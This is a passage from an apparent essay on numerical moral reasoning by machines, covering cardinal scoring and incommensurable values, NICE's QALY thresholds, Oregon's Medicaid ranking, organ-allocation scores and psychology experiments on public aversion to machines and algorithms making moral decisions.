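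| | Autonomy | Harm prevention (1, 2, 3) | Total | Harm prevention (1, 4, 9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | High: 3 | Low: 1 | **4** | Low: 1 | **4** |
| Call a nurse | Low: 1 | Medium: 2 | **3** | Medium: 4 | **5** |

With the first set of labels the robot accepts the refusal, and with the second it calls a nurse, even though the designers agree on every rating. If their ratings express only order, both sets of labels are equally correct, so the total has no moral meaning. A lexical ordering avoids this problem. A robot that puts harm prevention first calls the nurse under either set of labels, because calling rates medium on harm prevention and accepting the refusal rates low.

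Even with good interval scales for both duties, the designer would need an exchange rate for how many units of harm prevention one unit of autonomy is worth. Someone has to decide that rate, because no instrument can supply it.

### Values that may have no common scale

Some philosophers think there is no exchange rate between certain values. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value either. For example, someone might find neither a career as a lawyer nor a career as a clarinettist better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but many people would still find neither better.

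Raz adds that refusing to trade something is sometimes part of valuing it. A person who would name a price for giving up a friend's company has misunderstood friendship. On this view, a robot could err simply by scoring a resident's dignity against the cost of a nurse's time, whatever it then decided.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that some options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Mozart was plainly a greater artist than a talentless sculptor. If that sculptor improved in tiny steps until he reached Michelangelo's level, no single step could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must also be comparable, and Chang says they are *on a par*.

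A machine that reduces each option to a total cannot represent parity, because one total is always greater than, less than or equal to another. A designer could allow for parity by having the machine treat close totals as undecided, for example with the grey range in Narayanan's reasoner. The machine would then need another way to decide, such as asking a person or drawing lots.

Economists reply that people make these trade-offs anyway, whatever they say about them. Suppose a council pays £1 million for a crash barrier that should save one life and refuses to pay £4 million for another that should also save one. It has valued a life at between £1 million and £4 million. A robot must act too, and an observer could work out from its actions how much of one consideration it gives up for another.

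People make trade-offs even when they don't mention them, but this doesn't establish that a single scale exists. If a council's past spending implies a much lower value for a life, and it then spends £10 million to rescue one trapped miner, its choices imply two conflicting values. An analyst can get one scale from them only by declaring one of the choices a mistake, which is a moral judgement. A rate worked out afterwards may also describe a decision without having been the reason for it.

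Collecting more choices does not remove the difficulty. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using survey answers about dilemmas as a benchmark for ethical machines. A machine's score on such a benchmark measures how closely its decisions match average opinion, which can be wrong. Weights fitted to people's choices could help a designer predict what the public will accept, but they could not show that the resulting decisions are right.

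### Quality-adjusted life years in Britain

Narayanan says that the use of numbers in ethical decisions is unfamiliar to humans, but health services have scored life and suffering for decades.

The *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, combines how long people live with how well. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. If a medicine gives a patient four more years at a quality of 0.5, the gain is two QALYs. If it costs £64,000 more than the existing treatment, the health service would pay £32,000 per QALY.

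The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether medicines are good value for the National Health Service in England, compares that figure with a threshold range, now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Until 31 March 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000, so the medicine in the example would have been above it. NICE does not apply the new range to medicines it has already rejected, although a company with a good reason can ask for a new appraisal. Two medicines with the same cost per QALY can therefore get different decisions because NICE appraised them at different times.

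NICE's committees have always considered more than the threshold. They also weigh the strength of the evidence, and they accept a price about 10% higher on average for treatments that can cure. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold ranges from £100,000 to £300,000. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates and expects the new threshold to add three to five medicines a year.

Rejections have nevertheless led to campaigns by patients who could not get certain cancer drugs. After these campaigns, ministers in England set up a separate Cancer Drugs Fund in 2011 to pay for the drugs. The health service kept the threshold and paid for some of the exceptions from this fund.

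The latest increase in the threshold came out of a trade deal. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* presents the increase both as a response to longstanding calls from patient groups and as part of a partnership that exempts British medicines from US tariffs for at least three years. Ministers also took a new power to direct NICE on the threshold. NICE defended this, arguing that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends.

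In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, Edwards (2026), a health economist at Bangor University, objects to both the higher figure and the shift of control. She expects the deal to cost the health service around £3 billion, and cites York University research suggesting that the same money spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as treatment would. She accepts the QALY as a unit and uses it to dispute how the government is spending.

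The quality figures are less reliable than the figures in pounds. NICE gets them from a short health questionnaire, using a mathematical model called a *value set* to turn the answers into a single number. NICE has now replaced the old value set, which was based on data from the early 1990s, with one it believes better reflects how people in Britain think about health today.

Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that the new values could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve life without extending it. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade body, which has an interest in higher scores. Still, as in the painkiller example, a medicine could help patients exactly as much as before and fail NICE's assessment because the scale has changed.

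### Whose life gets the lower score

The most persistent objection to QALYs concerns disability. Suppose a value set assigns 0.6 to life with a certain disability. Giving a person with that disability ten more years of life then yields 6 QALYs. Giving ten more years to someone in full health yields 10, so it looks like better value at the same cost.

For this reason, the US National Council on Disability has called for a moratorium on QALYs in public health insurance, according to *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans*. The paper adds that the people who supply the ratings usually do not have the disability they are rating. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do.

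Using disabled people's own ratings would narrow the gap, but people disagree about whether a health service should use them. According to *Expensive care*, health economists generally want the preferences of the general public, since the public decides as citizens, while some ethicists want the ratings of disabled people. More careful measurement cannot resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whose answers to measure.

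### Oregon's ranking

Oregon went further than Britain and tried to rank nearly all medical treatments. In 1987, seven-year-old Coby Howard died after Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and state senator, argued that thousands of poorer Oregonians lacked even basic care. He proposed insuring more people and paying only for the treatments that mattered most.

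An Oregon commission held eleven public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey, according to *Priority setting in health care*. It used what it learned to rate the quality of life in different states of health, then ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. In May 1990 it produced a list of about 2,000 procedures. Perry and Hotze (2011) report in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that, under this list, the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendix surgery.

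Correct arithmetic can rank a tooth cap above an appendix operation. Suppose a $50 cap brings 0.01 units of benefit and a $5,000 operation brings 0.9. The cap costs $5,000 per unit and the operation about $5,560, so the cap ranks higher. The formula measures the benefit per dollar across many patients, while most people looking at the list were thinking of one patient who would die without surgery.

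Faulty data probably contributed to the 1990 outcry too. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published cost-effectiveness estimates, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which used a revised method. The outcry is therefore weak evidence of how people would receive an accurate ranking by cost-effectiveness.

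Oregon's commission abandoned its first method, sorted treatments into broad categories and moved individual items by hand where the result defied common sense. The plan still had critics. Al Gore, then a senator, called it a "bold mistake", and the ethicist Robert Veatch feared that a commission dominated by doctors would be too strictly utilitarian. Other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little protest, whereas Oregon stated in writing which people and treatments it would not pay for.

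In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, saying it valued a disabled person's life less than the life of someone without a disability. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the federal analysis, which drew on a test that replaced every rating from the telephone survey with 0.5. More than 120 services moved at least 30 places on the list, and one moved 161. The ranking therefore depended heavily on the survey, which federal lawyers said turned stereotypes about disability into numbers.

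The lawyers also noticed that Oregon ranked liver transplants at line 366 for most patients with cirrhosis, but at line 690, below the cutoff, for those whose cirrhosis alcohol had caused. They found no sign that the operation worked less well for those patients. They did not object to ranking itself, and said Oregon could still consider a treatment's cost and effectiveness.

Oregon revised the list and has used it since 1994. From 2008 it ranked treatments within nine broad categories, giving more weight to prevention and chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The legislature sets a cutoff on the list, and the plan generally pays for whatever is above it. The list currently has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470, according to Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026).

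Oregon's ranking outlasted its use of QALYs. Disability Rights Oregon's *Oregon Passes Senate Bill 1508-A to Ban Quality-Adjusted Life-Years in Oregon* argues that the formula counted a disabled child's life for less than another child's. The state removed an explicit reference to QALYs from its method in 2017, and Gingerich (2024), in *Changes to HERC statute*, describes a law that has barred the commission from using them or similar measures since January 2025.

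From January 2027, a treatment's place on the list will no longer decide whether the plan pays for it. The list will only guide judgements about whether a treatment is medically necessary. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says patients will gain cover for conditions such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia. Wilson estimates that the change will raise what the state pays the organisations that run the plan by about 0.7%.

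Federal officials want Oregon to follow the same Medicaid rules as other states, so this ending does not show that Oregonians had tired of numbers. In February 2026 Kitzhaber and the organisations that run the plan helped stop a bill that would have taken the list out of state law, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026). He defends the list as a transparent and accountable way to decide what the plan covers. In Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026), the reporter admits that the bill is hard even to describe, although one in three Oregonians is on the plan. The list may have lasted partly because few Oregonians knew how it worked.

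### Scores for organs and for statistical lives

Organ allocation comes closer to the robot's problem, because it ranks identifiable people, and those at the bottom may die. Since 2002 American hospitals have offered livers largely according to a score that uses blood tests to predict who will soon die without a transplant. Doctors later found that the score put women at a disadvantage. One of the tests, for creatinine, tends to make women's kidneys look healthier than they are. In 2023 the transplant network changed the formula and gave women extra points.

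The kidney waiting list had a similar flaw. A common formula raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients, which could delay when their waiting time began to count. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients the adjustment had harmed.

In 2013 the parents of a ten-year-old girl in Philadelphia challenged a rule that put children under 12 behind older patients for adult lungs. A federal judge ordered an exception for her, and the transplant network let other children apply for one. Each of these disputes changed a formula or a related rule without ending the use of scores.

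American regulators use the *value of a statistical life* to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose it would be, so the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million.

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency faced an outcry over analyses that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it. Regulators kept using a single value of life for adults of all ages.

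### When people tolerated the scores

These cases show what provoked resistance to scores and what officials changed to calm it. They do not measure public opinion, because officials may keep a score they find useful even if the people it affects have never heard of it.

The fiercest objections were to scores that made one group's lives count for less, such as disabled people in Oregon or pensioners in analyses of air pollution. Scores that estimated a medical fact, such as the chance of dying within months, stayed in use even when they were used to choose between named patients. Critics of the liver transplant score complained that it underestimated women's need, and officials could correct that while keeping the principle that the sickest go first. Objections to how a formula valued lives were more fundamental, and officials usually had to remove an input to meet them.

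Scoring was easier to defend for livers because there are too few of them however they are allocated, so a critic of the score has to propose another way of choosing who gets one. Oregon's budget was a less convincing limit because a legislature can raise more money.

People could also challenge decisions. NICE's committees can look beyond the threshold, Oregon's commissioners moved treatments on the state's list by hand, and a judge intervened in the lung case. Perry and Hotze point out that Oregon's list moved responsibility from obscure officials to legislators, whom voters could hold to account. But this openness also caused an uproar, which led some health scholars to conclude that doctors should ration quietly at the bedside instead.

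### Why robots may be different

Most of these conditions are absent when a car has to choose in an emergency which of two people to hit. A committee can spend months assessing a medicine and can hear an appeal, but the car has less than a second to decide and nobody can reverse a collision. Many people also judge it worse for a car to swerve and kill someone who was safe on the pavement than for a health service to withhold a drug from someone dying of a disease, even when the number of deaths is the same.

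The car's case also doesn't involve a shortage like that of donor livers. The danger exists partly because somebody put the car on the road, so "someone has to lose" is a weaker excuse. If the manufacturer keeps the weights secret, people have no equivalent of Oregon's public hearings or legislators.

Age makes the problem worse. Narayanan's version of the dilemma gives a young pedestrian more protection, much as the 2003 analyses assigned less value to older people. American regulators could not sustain that discount, even though it applied to anonymous people facing small risks.

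The precedents fit a self-driving car's everyday work better. When the planner sets how much room to leave a cyclist, it divides small risks among strangers, as a safety regulator does, and its designers could publish the weights and revise them as the transplant network revised its formulas. A care robot that scores a missed dose and then calls a nurse also leaves the final decision to a person. But in every official precedent, people knew that a human had approved the result, so even for these uses the precedents don't show whether people would accept a result that no human had approved.

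## Experiments on whether a machine may make moral decisions

To see how people's judgment of a decision changes when no human has approved it, researchers can describe the decision to two groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that a machine did. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups' answers is almost certainly due to who supposedly made the decision.

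*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies, most of which use this comparison. Participants in the United States or Canada read short stories online, usually for 20 or 30 cents.

### The same decision by a person or a machine

In the driving study, some participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and others read that "an autonomous computer program" would. They then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for the driver or program they had read about to make such decisions, that this driver or program should be the one to make them, and that the law or someone else should forbid it. The three ratings, with the last one reversed, make up a *permissibility* score.

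The parole study compared a supercomputer called CompNet with a state committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. In the surgery study, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate, and the child dies. In the drone study, either a colonel or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. It misses him and kills four children on their way to school.

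| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike, children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, and the doctor and the colonel also scored just below it. The low scores for machines therefore partly reflect unease about anyone making these decisions, so the gap between the human and machine scores is a better measure of aversion to machines. The gap is largest for parole, but that comparison was uneven because the committee had relevant expertise and CompNet was a general-purpose computer.

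Participants who rated driving and parole decisions did not know what the decider would choose, so they may have expected the machine to choose badly. The surgery and drone stories rule this out, because the human and the machine make the same choice with the same result. Participants also rated the machine lower when the result was good, giving HealthComp 2.71 and the doctor 3.43 in a version of the surgery story where the child recovers. HealthComp's score was no higher than the doctor's in the earlier study, where the patient died.

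These results are good evidence that some people object to a machine deciding at all, however well it decides, but they do not isolate that objection completely. The surgery and drone stories describe the machine, but not the doctor or the colonel, as "statistics-based", so some participants may have disliked the statistics more than the machine. Bigman and Gray also did not test non-moral decisions, and they accept that people might be just as averse to machines making those.

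### What people think a machine lacks

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a complete mind. It draws on *mind perception* research, which studies the mental abilities people attribute to others. These abilities fall into two groups: *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion.

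In the parole study, participants rated the computer or the committee from 1 to 5 on six thinking abilities and six feeling abilities. The computer averaged 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the committee averaged 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling.

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of the 1.62-point gap in permissibility is associated with differences in perceived thinking and feeling. The computer scored 1.15 points lower than the committee for thinking. With the decider and the feeling rating held constant, each extra point for thinking was associated with a permissibility rating about 0.68 points higher. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.78 points, so perceived thinking accounts for about half of the gap. The same calculation for feeling gives 0.18 points, and the rest remains unexplained.

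The balance between thinking and feeling varied, and Bigman and Gray's wording may be one reason. Their original surgery and drone stories described the doctor and the colonel as having a great capacity for compassion and the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When they repeated the drone study without these descriptions, the machine scored 1.65 and the colonel 2.77, almost the same as before, so the wording had not caused the aversion.

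It may still have made feeling look more important. The table converts the published results into points on the permissibility scale.

| Study | Compassion mentioned? | Gap | Part linked to thinking | Part linked to feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Drone, children die | Yes | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Drone, good and bad outcomes | Yes | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
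| Drone, children die (repeat) | No | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Parole | No | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Surgery, child recovers | No | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

The two parts can add up to more than the gap when the unexplained remainder favours the machine. Feeling accounted for more of the gap than thinking in all three studies that mentioned compassion, but in only one of the three that did not, and in the successful surgery the part due to feeling was not statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise and the stories differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that mentioning compassion makes feeling matter more.

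Mediation analysis cannot prove that people object to machines making moral decisions because they think machines lack minds. In these studies, Bigman and Gray measured people's beliefs about the machine's mind but did not manipulate them. Someone who disapproves of a decision may then rate the decider as having less mind. The drone data show signs of this, since participants attributed more mind to the deciders after a successful strike than after a failed one. Another belief, such as that nobody can hold a machine to account, could also explain both the disapproval and the low rating of the machine's mind.

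In another study, Bigman and Gray did vary both abilities, but in a human decider, a colonel described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. His permissibility score was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. So both abilities affect who people think may decide, at least when the decider is human.

The same perceptions seem to soften people's reactions when a machine does wrong. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* that people reacted less strongly to unethical decisions by an AI than to those by a human, which they attribute to the AI's lower perceived agency and experience. The public could therefore be less indignant at a machine's bad decisions than at a human's, even if they are reluctant to let the machine decide.

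### Advice, feeling and expertise

Bigman and Gray tried to reduce the aversion in three ways, all using the story of the injured child.

One experiment tested whether people would accept a machine, HealthComp, that only advised a doctor. Of 100 people, 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. This is encouraging for care robots, but it doesn't help with cars, which in an emergency must act before a person can consider their advice.

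People may still prefer the advice to come from a human. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, on AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. According to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, participants were more averse to these systems than to human advisors even when both gave the same advice. This aversion is compatible with the earlier result, because the 64 people who wanted the doctor to hear from HealthComp were not offered a second human opinion instead.

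Giving the machine apparent feelings did little to make people accept it as a moral decision-maker. Bigman and Gray played participants a recording in which HealthComp either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. The expressive version raised its rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. They suggest that an emotional machine unsettles people, which cancels out any benefit. The test was also weak, because participants still thought the expressive machine felt very little.

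Expertise had a much larger effect, but only when people could compare HealthComp with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. The other 28% chose the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions would fail 20 more times in every 100. Some of them may believe that no machine should make such a decision, whatever its success rate.

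In a separate experiment, each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the decider's success rate to 95% made no significant difference to the ratings. The expert machine scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People who live with a robot are usually in a similar position to these participants, because they judge one machine without a human doing the same job beside it.

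A high success rate is also incomplete evidence of good moral conduct. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) explain that people's trust in an AI system depends on both whether it works and whether it is morally good. They warn that people may assume a more intelligent machine is also more moral, although intelligence need not bring better aims. People could therefore accept an expert machine without anyone having checked its values.

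### Applying rules that people have settled

People might be more willing to accept a machine that makes no moral judgements of its own. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies of moral compliance, reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* They expected people to value a machine that has nothing to gain from bending the rules.

The first four studies used stories in which either an AI or a human executive was responsible for making sure a company followed its ethical rules, such as those on how its suppliers treat workers. The stories made clear that breaking the rules could be profitable. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy from the company on a seven-point scale. In the first study, about athletic shoes, the average was 4.88 with the AI in charge and 4.53 with the executive. Australian students gave similar answers about milk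 (5.14 and 4.64) and T-shirts (4.86 and 4.48).

Willingness to buy shoes is indirect evidence of who people think should enforce moral rules. The third study, about a bank, provides more direct evidence because participants also answered questions, adapted from Bigman and Gray, about whether the compliance work was appropriate. The AI's combined score was 5.24 and the executive's was 4.21, and the AI scored higher on both kinds of question.

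However, comparing the AI with an executive favored the AI. The bank's executives were paid according to profits, and participants suspected the human of ulterior motives much more than the AI (4.36 versus 3.02). An independent inspector with no bonus at stake would have been a fairer comparison.

The fourth study was designed to test whether suspicion of motives explains the AI's lead. Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, and predicted that the lead would then disappear. Intentions to buy fell sharply for both, but the AI's lead stayed at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the executive's motives more than the AI's, so the study does not establish how much of the lead comes from suspicion and how much from something else people like about the AI.

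The fifth study compared two roles, compliance and decision-making. Its 302 American participants read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to apply them, while the rest read that it needed someone to decide the rules. Participants then used a slider to show whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes in that role. The scale ran from 0, a complete preference for Everett, to 100, a complete preference for Evalu8, with 50 meaning no preference.

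The average was 46.89 for compliance and 34.47 for decision-making. Compliance clearly made the AI more acceptable, but both averages are on the human side of 50. The margin of error for compliance runs from about 41 to 53, so that result is consistent with no preference. This study does not show that people prefer an AI to a human even for compliance, and the claim that they do depends on the four studies with the executive.

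The AI may have lost its lead because Everett was not described as an executive, or because participants now had to compare him directly with the AI. The study changed both at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. Participants also disagreed sharply, which the averages do not show. Their answers were so spread out that many people must have put the slider near one end or the other.

In the compliance group, 35% of participants gave the AI's lack of ulterior motives as a reason, compared with 18% in the decision-making group. Participants in the decision-making group more often said that moral situations need a human (52%, compared with 33% in the compliance group).

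A care robot that never enters a bedroom without permission complies with a rule in this sense, and people might accept it for the same reasons. But Nyilasy and colleagues concede that compliance can require judgement when rules are ambiguous or conflict. Narayanan proposed metric-based ethics for such cases, as when a car can avoid a cyclist only by hitting a mother and child.

### Whether the aversion is weakening

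Far more people use AI every day now than in 2018, and familiarity might have made them less wary of it. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, their responses were slightly negative, by 0.21 standard deviations. This aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgements of how competent AI is.

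By the same measure, the gap in Bigman and Gray's driving study was 1.60 standard deviations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pooled studies cover consumer responses in general, not only responses to moral decisions. The pooled responses were most negative towards AI with a body, such as robots, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business. Self-driving cars fall in the areas where resistance was strongest. American drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025.

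The decline fits the idea that daily use reduces aversion, but better products or changes in researchers' questions could also explain it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fifth study, people with a more favourable attitude to AI tended to move the slider further towards it. If using AI improves people's attitudes, they may come to accept it in moral roles too. Still, this recent sample leaned clearly towards the human for moral decisions.

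*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) suggests why familiarity alone might not be enough. It reviews more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the decision does not need to be tailored to the individual.

Parole decisions would fail the second condition, however accurate the computer becomes, if people think parole should depend on the individual prisoner's remorse. A rule that applies to everyone would meet the condition more easily, which may be part of the appeal of AI in compliance roles. The surgery result is harder to explain this way, since 72% chose the more successful machine to decide about one child, though they may have seen the operation as a matter of probability.

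Some recent experiments found little or no difference in how people judge humans and machines, but they used different questions. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told 1,002 American adults about a runaway train carrying four miners, who would die unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. The share who thought it permissible to divert the train was 71.1% for both a repairman and a robot. But a person could think the robot's action permissible and still not want a robot in charge of the switch.

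When Chen and Xie added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, approval fell from 71.1% to 61.8%. Every real robot has human programmers, and a public debate or court case would draw attention to them. The higher figure may therefore overstate how many people would approve in practice.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, written by people or language models. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they were no more likely to agree with one source than the other. People may find a machine's moral reasoning as convincing as a human's without wanting the machine to make the final decision.

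None of these later experiments repeated the 2018 stories, so they cannot show whether the driving score of 2.80 would be higher today.

### From a short story to life with a robot

Researchers can use short written stories, called *vignettes*, to isolate the effect of whether a person or a machine decides, which a general survey about robotaxis cannot do. The stories can also describe situations that no ethics committee would allow researchers to stage, such as a drone strike on a suburb.

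But Bigman and Gray's participants judged what should happen to strangers, and someone whose own child needed the operation might answer differently. Bigman and Gray also note that people in countries where robots are more familiar, perhaps Japan, might be more accepting. We can learn little from their life-and-death dilemmas about the small moral choices a care robot would mostly face, such as whether to remind a resident about her medicine a third time.

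The stories also contained few robots. The parole study represented CompNet with a picture of a supercomputer, and HealthComp had no body. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that earlier research on mind and morality mostly concerned robots or AI in general, and that how far the results apply to real systems is unclear. Acceptance of a particular robot may depend on its appearance, its manners and who owns it, which participants cannot learn from a few sentences about a computer.

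In *Not all AI is created equal*, responses to AI and to humans differed less as studies came closer to real conditions. People may therefore be less averse to machines in practice than in hypothetical scenarios, although the result comes from consumer studies in general.

People may also act differently from what their answers suggest. In the staged fire described earlier, even volunteers who had just watched the robot navigate badly followed it. A hospital patient who thinks no machine should decide about surgery might accept its decision when no doctor is available, and one who approves of it in a questionnaire might refuse when the operation is her own.

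## Experiments on deciding by calculation

People who reject a machine's moral decision may dislike the machine itself, or they may dislike deciding by calculation and assume that machines decide that way. If they dislike the method, they should also object to a human who calculates. Psychologists were studying reactions to such humans long before the question came up about robots.

### Putting a price on a life

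In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who decides how a hospital uses its resources. In the taboo version, he can pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. The experiment also varied which option he chose and whether he found the choice easy or agonised over it.

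Participants condemned Robert for choosing the money. They also thought less of him for saving Johnny after long thought than for saving him at once. In the tragic version, they thought better of him for deciding slowly. Participants therefore judged his deliberation as well as his choice.

Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive even to be asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth.

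This could be a problem for a numerical ethical reasoner, because it weighs its options even when the answer is obvious. Suppose a resident has fallen, and a care robot compares her risk of injury with the cost of a nurse's visit before calling one. A robot with ranked rules would call without making the comparison. The resident gets the same help from both, but the first robot resembles the Robert who had to think about whether Johnny was worth the money.

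A self-driving car also makes a taboo trade-off when it combines the risk of injury with delay and discomfort in a single score. Choosing between hitting a child in the road and an adult on the pavement is a tragic trade-off. If people knew about both calculations, they might find the everyday scoring more offensive.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. If a manufacturer pointed out that every driver balances safety against arriving on time, some objections would probably fade without any change to the car.

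However, Robert's story is about money, so it does not show that people would object to a machine that scores only moral considerations, such as harm and autonomy.

### Objections to maximising

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, tested whether people dislike algorithms because of how they think algorithms decide. They focused on *maximisation*, a consequentialist strategy of choosing a measurable outcome and doing whatever should produce the most of it.

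The researchers first checked whether people associate maximisation with algorithms. Each of 707 participants read about one of seven decisions at a health insurer, such as whether to cover a prescribed medicine or which customers should receive advertisements. On a five-point scale, participants rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than a human employee to maximise, and the difference was similar for all seven decisions.

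In the next study, 706 people imagined that their insurer had started using an algorithm for one of these decisions. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would). The average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. People were more inclined to switch the more they saw the decision as a moral matter (a correlation of 0.42) and the more they thought maximisation was an unacceptable way to make it (0.41).

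Two further studies by Dietvorst and Bartels, with 201 and 405 participants, compared decisions that seemed to involve morality to different degrees, which Bigman and Gray had not done. Participants considered six decisions, ranging from who should get shop coupons to whom a helicopter should rescue from a flood, and read that a person and an algorithm would be equally accurate. The more a decision seemed to them to involve morality, the more they preferred the person. This was still true when the researchers controlled for how important participants thought the decision was.

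The last study varied the method directly. Participants read that an insurer had chosen either a human employee or an algorithm as its new decision-maker on which prescriptions to cover. Some also read that the company would train the new decision-maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes". The table shows how likely the 1,500 people who passed the comprehension check were to switch insurers.

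| Decision-maker | No mention of training | Trained to maximise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 | 0.17 |

Learning that the employee would maximise made people more likely to leave, by about half a standard deviation. Learning the same about the algorithm led to an increase only about as large as its margin of error, which makes sense if people had already assumed it would maximise.

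The study also gives a rough idea of how much the method matters. Resistance to the algorithm was 0.81 points higher than resistance to the employee when the employee had no training, and 0.42 points higher when both maximised. About half of the extra resistance therefore disappeared when the human used the same method. The rest may be an objection to machines as such, although Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may have expected the employee to keep some moral rules in mind despite the training.

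Maximisation in this study was narrower than metric-based ethics, which can also score duties. Participants read that the decision-maker would weigh "only" measurable costs and benefits, so some may have objected to the exclusion of everything else. The insurer also did not say which outcomes it would maximise, and many customers would probably guess profit. They might react more mildly to a hospital that maximised recoveries.

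Dietvorst and Bartels say it is unclear what kind of algorithm people would accept for moral decisions. A designer could forbid the algorithm from breaking moral rules while it maximises good outcomes, but they doubt this is feasible, because so many rules could apply and people disagree about them. A care robot with a few tasks would need far fewer rules than a general-purpose machine, so their doubt applies less to it.

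### What the numbers leave out

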